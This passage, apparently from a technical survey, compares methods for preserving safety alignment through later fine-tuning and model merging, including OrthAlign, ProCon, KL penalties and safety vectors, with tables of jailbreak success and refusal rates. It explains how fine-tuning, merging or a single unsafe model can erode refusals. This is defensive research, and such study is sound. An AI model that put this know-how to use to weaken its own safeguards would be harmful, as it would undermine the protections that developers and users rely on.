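| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| DPO, harmlessness first | 66.5% | 72.3% | 69.4% |
| DPO, helpfulness first | 75.1% | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

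On these figures, the order of plain DPO stages hardly affects the average, but whichever objective comes last gains nine or ten points. With OrthAlign, 96% of the harmlessness gain survives helpfulness training on Plaut's persistence measure, compared with 54% under plain DPO. In the opposite order, OrthAlign gives no extra protection, since 63% of the helpfulness gain survives, compared with 64% under plain DPO. Its higher average in that order comes entirely from stronger harmlessness, the objective trained last.

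OrthAlign also protected harmlessness through a third stage of training. After the models were trained on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, 87.3% of the OrthAlign model's responses were harmless, compared with 52.7% for plain DPO. The two methods had similar helpfulness and truthfulness scores.

### Anchoring the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, hold fixed a model's refusal direction. They compute it in each layer by averaging the hidden states at the end of malicious instructions, subtracting the average for benign ones, and scaling the result to length one. Earlier research had found that pushing hidden states along this direction makes a model refuse, and that removing the component along it makes the model comply. Du and colleagues recalculated the direction during fine-tuning and found that it rotated steadily away from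 the original, with the sharpest turn in the first pass through the data.

Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the usual loss. For every token of a training response, it compares the current value of r·h with its value in the original model, where h is the hidden state and r is the original refusal direction. The penalty grows with the difference. This resembles a moment constraint, except that it fixes an internal number for each token instead of the average of some feature of the responses.

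A strong penalty throughout training reduced learning. Applying it only during a warm-up period, when the direction would otherwise turn fastest, worked better. Du and colleagues also added 1,000 safety examples, because ordinary training data contain only benign instructions and so do not constrain the hidden states for harmful ones.

The training data combined 6,659 reasoning problems with 10,000 general dialogues. The table shows the average success rate across six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks.

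| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| With safety examples only | 35.3% | – | – |
| With ProCon only | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| With both | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on 500 reasoning problems stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every ProCon run shown. Protection also held up fairly well when the researchers mixed 100 answers that complied with malicious instructions into LLaMA2's training data. Attacks then succeeded 67.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.8% with ProCon and 15.2% with both.

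These success rates count any response without a standard harmless phrase as a success, so they partly measure wording. On LLaMA2, ProCon lowered GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings, which range from 1 to 5, from 3.33 to 1.39, but adding the safety examples brought no further benefit (1.44). On the other two models, adding the examples lowered the ratings further. For those models, it is hard to tell how much of the combined result is due to ProCon without a comparison with safety examples alone. The warm-up also lengthens training, and its best duration varied between models.

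Cao and colleagues found that the internal change behind weakened refusals appears just before the answer begins. Anchoring fits this finding, since ProCon applies its penalty to the tokens of the answer. But keeping r·h constant preserves refusals only as long as later layers keep using it in the same way.

### Replay and KL penalties on earlier prompts

A simpler approach is to keep training on the earlier data. Interleaved methods such as ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT use the whole earlier dataset. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied what a developer can do with only a small part of it.

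In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, and tried to confine the change to medicine. They used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's general behaviour. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving the examples more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

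The same examples were more useful in a KL penalty. This adds β D(q‖p), averaged over the earlier prompts, to the loss on the new task, where p is the original model and q is the model being trained. Together with DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, it gave the best trade-offs in this experiment. The penalty applies to prompts chosen to represent the behaviour worth keeping, unlike the usual penalty in reinforcement learning.

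The penalty probably beat replay because the answers Azarbal and colleagues replayed didn't come from Qwen. Some of those answers were good only in comparison with a worse alternative. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests, but replay data written by others contain refusals for only 80%. Fitting those data perfectly would lower the refusal rate to 80%, whereas a strong KL penalty would hold it at 95%. If the replayed answers were sampled from the original model, replay would minimise D(p‖q), which for small changes is nearly the same as D(q‖p), so the two methods should behave more alike, apart from sampling noise.

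A second experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. The protective data showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best trade-off between improving at mathematics and not confirming wrong answers, and the KL penalty and a penalty on changes in hidden states were also promising. However, results varied widely across six training seeds.

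In both experiments, protection depended on what the added examples covered. Replay on Qwen worked better with a more varied safety dataset, and only corrections of greatest-common-divisor errors stopped Gemma from confirming errors of that kind. In a toy task, Gemma learned to colour points by rules that depended on a trigger word. Retraining it on reversed colours for words about positive emotions destroyed its accuracy on all the other categories. Replaying one word from another category usually rescued little beyond that word. Replaying five rescued more of the category and sometimes helped others, but words about negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the retrained ones, recovered slowly. So a developer protecting refusals needs examples similar to the new training data, where interference is likely to be worst.

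Qwen's medical advice data and Gemma's mathematics data both had a bias that a person could easily spot by reading them. The experiments therefore provide less evidence about data whose harmful effects are hard to foresee.

### Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

All of these methods try to shield the earlier behaviour from a separate new objective. A developer who can score the same responses on both objectives can instead give one objective priority. Suppose a refusal scores 9 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, a careful answer 8 and 7, and an unguarded answer 4 and 10. With equal weights, the careful answer wins. If helpfulness gets 70% of the weight, the unguarded answer wins by 8.2 to 7.3. If the developer first requires a safety score of at least 7 and only then compares helpfulness, the careful answer wins however much helpfulness matters.

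The ideal counterpart excludes every response below the safety threshold, then tilts towards the more helpful of those that remain. As with any exclusion, the safety requirement then survives any amount of helpfulness training. The constrained objective of Wachi and colleagues also gives safety priority, but its threshold applies to average safety, so very safe answers to some requests can compensate for unsafe answers to others.

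The threshold is essential because a strict ranking, which compared helpfulness only when safety scores were exactly equal, would place the refusal, with its 9, above the careful answer. This would push the model towards refusing whenever a refusal seemed even slightly safer. A threshold avoids this but depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy near the cut-off, where a small error can exclude a good answer or admit a harmful one.

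Training also makes the rule less strict. A developer could turn the ranking into preference pairs, with the careful answer above the refusal and the refusal above the unguarded answer, and run DPO on them. This would normally make unguarded answers less likely without ruling them out, so a later stage trained on helpfulness alone could bring them back.

### Data needs and costs to the new skill

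The experiments used different models and tests, so the figures below are not a ranking of the methods. They show how much less of the new skill a model learned with each method than with unprotected training in the same experiment.

| Method | Earlier material it needs | Change in the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | 400 reference examples | Jailbreak resistance: +1.6 points (Qwen), −5.4 (Llama) |
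| OrthAlign | First stage's weight change and 3,000 examples | Helpfulness: −1.2 points |
| ProCon with safety examples | Malicious and benign instructions, plus 1,000 safety examples | Reasoning accuracy: −0.4 to +1.0 points |
| Replay, as tested against OGPSA | 10,000 general examples | Jailbreak resistance: −22.4 points (Qwen), −24.1 (Llama) |
| KL penalty on earlier prompts | About 300 prompts and the original model | Depends on the penalty's strength |

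For a customer fine-tuning a released model, access matters as much as these costs. OrthAlign needs the weights from before and after the safety stage, and developers often release only the later version. A KL penalty needs only the released model and a set of dangerous requests, because the model generates the answers. Gradient projection can use the same material, with the model's refusals as reference examples. ProCon needs access to the hidden states. A customer who can only upload data to a developer's fine-tuning service can't change the loss or the updates, so the remaining option is replay, preferably of refusals the model wrote. Someone with the weights can also try to repair the model after fine-tuning by merging it with a safer one.

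## Merging separately trained models

A developer who wants a model to be both safe and helpful can train two copies of it, one on each objective, instead of training one copy in two stages. The developer then combines the copies' weights by arithmetic, which takes seconds and needs no data. Because the copies are trained separately, the result doesn't depend on the order of training. But neither run can adapt to the other, and averaging the weights, the simplest way to merge, weakens any constraint that only one of the models has learned.

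### Adding weight changes to a common base

Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared starting model, called the base, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes that two training runs make to them. A merge has the weights

θ = θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂

Setting both coefficients to 1 adds the full changes, a method known as task arithmetic. Setting both to ½ averages the two models. A negative coefficient pushes the model away from what was learned in the corresponding run.

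Suppose a safety run raises the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request from 0 to ln 9, so that the model refuses 90% of the time, and a style run leaves the log-odds at 0. If the log-odds respond linearly to the weights, adding both runs' weight changes to the original model keeps refusals at 90%. Averaging the two fine-tuned models instead halves the log-odds, which lowers refusals to 75%. Averaging the safety model with three such style models lowers them to 63%, even though none of the style runs changed the refusal rate on its own.

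When the weight changes are very small, adding those from separately trained models gives nearly the same result as training in stages. With one gradient step of size η per stage, the merge lacks only the η² term, which arises because the second stage computes its gradient at weights the first stage has already changed.

The shared base matters because a network's hidden units have no natural order. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A single layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points therefore mixes unrelated units, whereas the units in fine-tuned copies of one model mostly still correspond.

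LoRA has a similar ambiguity because it stores each weight change as a product of two matrices, BA, and different pairs can give the same product. If the matrices are single numbers, for example, B = A = 1 and B = A = −1 both represent a change of +1. Averaging the products gives +1, but averaging the factors separately gives 0, so merging two identical models the second way would return the base model without their fine-tuning.

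### The product of policies

If each run produces an exact tilt, there is a formula for the policy that joint training would have found. Let run k start from p and end at

q_k(y) = p(y) exp(r_k(y)/β) / Z_k

Then exp(r_k(y)/β) is proportional to q_k(y)/p(y). Training on the combined reward α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ with the same β multiplies p by the exponential of that sum over β, so its optimum is proportional to

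p(y) [q₁(y)/p(y)]^α₁ [q₂(y)/p(y)]^α₂ = p(y)^(1−α₁−α₂) q₁(y)^α₁ q₂(y)^α₂

This is a product of policies. The power of p corrects for the base already present in both q₁ and q₂. This factor disappears when the coefficients add up to 1, and it becomes a division by p when both are 1.

In the earlier example, the base gives a refusal, a careful answer and an unguarded answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Safety training multiplies the first two by 8, and helpfulness training multiplies the last two by 4. Combining the two trained policies in different ways gives these results:

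| Policy | Refusal | Careful answer | Unguarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only, q₁ | 0.356 | 0.533 | 0.111 |
| Helpfulness only, q₂ | 0.059 | 0.353 | 0.588 |
| Full-strength product, q₁q₂/p | 0.121 | 0.727 | 0.152 |
| The same without dividing by p | 0.076 | 0.686 | 0.238 |
| Half-strength product, √(q₁q₂) | 0.173 | 0.520 | 0.307 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.350 |

The full-strength product is exactly the policy that the two stages reach in sequence. Leaving out the correction counts the base twice, which makes unguarded answers more common because the base gives them half the time. The half-strength product, which corresponds to averaging, halves both tilts and makes unguarded answers almost three times as common as under safety training alone.

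Averaging the two models' probabilities is a different operation, equivalent to choosing one of the models at random for each response. The results differ most from those of multiplying probabilities when one model gives a response zero probability. If the safety model, q₁, never gave an unguarded answer, a product with any positive power of q₁ would never give one either, but the average would still give one 29% of the time.

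Training each model to a target doesn't prevent dilution. In the two-by-two example from the discussion of targets, the base was 50% safe and 70% helpful, and separate stages could each raise one of those figures to 90%. The half-strength product of the two resulting models is 73% safe and 78% helpful, well short of both targets. The full-strength product comes much closer, at 88% and 86%.

### When averaging weights approximates the product

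Averaging the logits of two models gives the half-strength product exactly, since the normalising constants cancel. Averaging the weights gives the same result only if the logits are linear in the weights. For a logit z with second-derivative matrix ∇²z, the two differ by approximately

z(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − average of z(θ₁) and z(θ₂) ≈ −⅛ (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ ∇²z (θ₁ − θ₂)

The error is small when the models are close together or the logits are nearly linear between them. Doubling the distance quadruples it.

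Song and Zheng give a related bound on the averaged model's loss, which exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most (M/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where M is the largest curvature of the loss. The bound is reassuring only if that mean is acceptable. Suppose one model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and the other 20%. Even with zero curvature, the bound guarantees only that the averaged model refuses at least √(0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 44% of the time.

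Curvature can also make a merged model less safe than either model in it. Suppose the log-odds of an unguarded answer are −2 + 4uv, where the weights u and v both start at 0. One fine-tuning run raises u to 1, and the other raises v to 1. The base model and both fine-tuned models give unguarded answers 12% of the time, as would any product of the fine-tuned models' policies. Averaging the weights raises the rate to 27%, and adding both full changes to the base raises it to 88%. Tests on the separate models would not reveal this increase, so a developer has to test the merged model itself.

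Large changes break the approximation in practice. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) took the weight difference between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version and multiplied it by more than 1. In theory, this only strengthens the tilt. But when the multiple rose from 1.1 to 2, accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

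### Predicting a training run from existing policies

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested the product directly by multiplying the models' probabilities instead of averaging their weights. They trained many copies of a small model, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, each on a different reward. They then trained further copies on combinations of those rewards and compared them with the products the theory predicts. The rewards ranged from simple text properties, such as readability, to scores from reward models.

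On mathematics problems, with rewards for correctness and length, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average response length. The best single-reward model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. When the rewards came from reward models, the product typically achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from actual training.

Matching the reward doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. For three mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, the product was always closer to the jointly trained policy than the base was, but its median KL divergence from that policy was still 58% of the base's. For models trained with DPO on fixed responses, the product recovered most of the reward gain but was closer than the base for only 13 of 32 combined rewards. Many experiments on sequential training use DPO, so they may have the same problem.

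The experiments also show that joint training dilutes each objective, as merging does. GRPO and DPO discard the scale of the reward, so a run on a combination of 16 rewards moves the model about as far from the base as a run on one. The joint run therefore divides a similar amount of change among more objectives. Averaging log-probabilities dilutes even more. If 16 models have independent changes of equal size, the average keeps a sixteenth of each change, and the total change is a quarter the size of one model's change. Hamidieh and colleagues scale the total back up, which leaves a quarter of each change. Without this adjustment, the product underestimated how far training would move the model, especially for combinations of many rewards.

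Some methods keep weight changes perpendicular to protect earlier training. Training on 20 different rewards produced weight changes that were almost perpendicular to one another, but the resulting changes in log-probability lay mostly in about 10 directions. Two training runs can therefore change the same behaviour through different weights, so near-perpendicular updates are poor evidence that merged models won't interfere.

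This overlap sometimes makes it possible to predict the outcome of training on a new reward. Hamidieh and colleagues computed a coverage score, which measures how well the existing models' log-probability changes explain the new reward on sample responses. They judged each prediction by whether it recovered half the reward gain and whether it ended closer than the base model to the trained policy. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed both criteria, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether the method predicts rare failures absent from the samples, or whether it works when the models learned from different sets of prompts. Both gaps matter for safety because harmful answers can be rare and safety stages usually have their own prompts.

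### Token by token or whole responses

The product formula applies to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Multiplying the next-token probabilities and normalising at every step is much easier than normalising over all possible responses, but it gives a different policy. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows this with two models that write two-token responses. Both choose opening X with probability 3/8 and opening Y with probability 5/8. After X, both models split evenly between two continuations. After Y, each model gives 90% probability to a different continuation.

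For the half-strength product, the continuations after X have a total weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. After Y, the total is only 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, because the models assign different probabilities to the continuations. The openings X and Y therefore have equal weights, 3/8 × 1 and 5/8 × 0.6, and the whole-response product starts with Y half the time. The token-by-token product starts with Y 62.5% of the time because it doesn't account for the difference between the models after Y. Averaging the models' parameters has the same limitation, since even if the logits were exactly linear in the parameters, the merged model would reproduce the token-by-token product.

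When two models differ from a common policy by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the two kinds of product is usually proportional to δ⁴, so it is negligible for very similar models. Kurennoy and colleagues found lower bounds on the average divergence of 0.7 to 1.6, depending on the mixing weights, for models specialised in mathematical accuracy and in brevity, and of 0.06 to 0.28 for models specialised in helpfulness and harmlessness.

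The correction generates several complete responses and chooses among them according to how much the models disagreed during generation. In the second experiment, answers chosen from 17 candidates scored slightly higher for harmlessness and slightly lower for helpfulness than uncorrected answers. The method needs many more candidates for long responses. When the two-token example is repeated many times, the number needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with length.

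Sampling more faithfully from the product doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to the jointly trained policy. Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted token-by-token samples to match the whole-response product in six settings. The average reward barely changed, and the corrected policy was further from the jointly trained one in all six. The remaining error must have come from something other than token-by-token sampling, such as training runs that stopped before reaching their exact tilts.

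### Merging back towards a less safe model

Hu and colleagues report the most detailed safety figures. They merged instruction-tuned models with the pretrained versions of the same models to reduce overconfidence. Merges about halfway between the two were often more accurate than either, with confidence that better matched their accuracy. The researchers also ran ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer). The table also includes instruction-following accuracy on IFEval.

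| Share of the instruction-tuning change | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 71.4 |

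Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back to its pretrained weights lowered its score by one point on IFEval and 28 on ToxiGen. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain. Every Qwen merge scored one to three points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, although Hu and colleagues state that no merge was less safe than the pretrained model. Most Gemma and Qwen merges also showed slightly more hazardous knowledge than both of their source models.

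This loss is far larger than dilution would suggest. If the log-odds of Gemma's ToxiGen score had moved in proportion to the weights, the merge at 0.9 would have scored about 84. A score that counts only whether the right option is more likely can exaggerate small changes, because many items may be close to the threshold. Testing merges between 0.9 and 1 would show whether the fall is as abrupt as it looks. Neither test measures refusals of dangerous requests, so the figures don't show how much of that constraint survived.

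Merging in one badly behaved model may also make the result less safe. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues warn in the title of a 2024 paper on merging and safety alignment that "one bad model spoils the bunch". The arithmetic of products shows how this could happen. Suppose three models refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time and a fourth refuses 5% of the time. Their equal-weight product refuses 81% of the time. If the fourth model refuses only 0.1% of the time, this falls to 62%, and at 0.001% it falls to 34%. Averaging the probabilities would give at least 71%, however bad the fourth model was. A product therefore gives an extreme model more influence than an average does, whether that model is extremely safe or extremely unsafe.

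### Adding safety back

The same arithmetic can repair a model after fine-tuning. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, added a safety vector, a weight change that restores safe behaviour, to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. They also dropped redundant parts of the fine-tuning change and rescaled the rest. The average unsafety score on their test across several fine-tuning domains fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for models trained with methods such as LoRA, and from 22.2% to 4.3% for models with all weights trained.

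In the idealised theory, adding a safety vector is another stage that applies the same tilt however much of the original safety training the fine-tuning removed. If much of that training remains, the vector adds to it and could make the model refuse more than it did before fine-tuning. A developer using this method should therefore also measure refusals of harmless requests and adjust the vector's coefficient.

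### Merging compared with sequential and joint training

Wachi and colleagues propose a merge that avoids diluting one of the two objectives. They first train a model for helpfulness, then continue training it for safety more strongly than necessary, and finally average the weights from before and after the safety stage. Both models contain the full helpfulness tilt, so averaging should leave it intact and weaken only the safety tilt. If q is the weight on the safer model and λ the strength of its safety stage, the ideal result is

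p(y) exp([r(y) + qλg(y)]/β) / Z

where r is the helpfulness reward and g the safety score. The developer can adjust q to find the right amount of safety without training a new model for each setting.

In the three-response example, suppose the strong safety stage multiplies refusals and careful answers by 64. Halfway between the two models, the factor is 8. This gives the full-strength product, with 12% refusals and 15% unguarded answers. Averaging a helpfulness-only model with an equally strong safety-only model would also reduce the helpfulness factor from 4 to 2, giving 22% refusals and 14% unguarded answers.

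Wachi and colleagues tested three mixing ratios on Alpaca-7B and report that their merge outperformed plain averaging of the separately trained models. This agrees with the theory and suggests that a developer who merges for flexibility may still benefit from training in sequence first.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) provides the broadest comparison with joint training. For each objective, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues ran DPO twice from the same base, once on the normal preference pairs and once with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. They added the difference between the two sets of weights, called the preference vector, to the base with a coefficient of 1. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for Llama-3.1-8B (higher is better) and the share of harmless factual questions that each model refused.

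| Method | How it combines the objectives | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | Joint reinforcement learning | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | Merge of two models trained with reinforcement learning | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| BFPO | Joint preference training | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| DPO, safety first | Joint preference training | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
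| Preference vectors | Merge of DPO models | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

With reinforcement learning, merging and joint training gave similar results. With preference training, the merged model was rated more helpful and much more harmless than the jointly trained models, though it refused more harmless questions. The experiment doesn't compare merging with sequential training, because "safety first" here means a rule for ranking responses within one run, not the order of two training stages.

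Part of the merge's advantage may come from making a larger change. In an exact tilt, swapping every preference reverses the reward, so subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's doubles the tilt. In the trained networks, the two weight changes pointed in roughly but not exactly opposite directions, with cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71. If the two changes are equally long, their difference is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either. Liang and colleagues found that the full vectors worked better than the normal DPO changes alone, particularly for harmlessness, and argue that the reversed training adds distinct information. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate that benefit from the effect of a larger weight change.

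Adding two more objectives removed part of the gains from the first two. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. Adding two more vectors, for honesty and for emotionally supportive answers, lowered it to 2.67, which left about 84% of the harmlessness gain and 67% of the helpfulness gain. Since every vector kept its coefficient of 1, these losses came from interference between the vectors, not from averaging. The effect also depended on which vector was added. Adding honesty alone raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27, while adding emotional support alone lowered it to 1.04.
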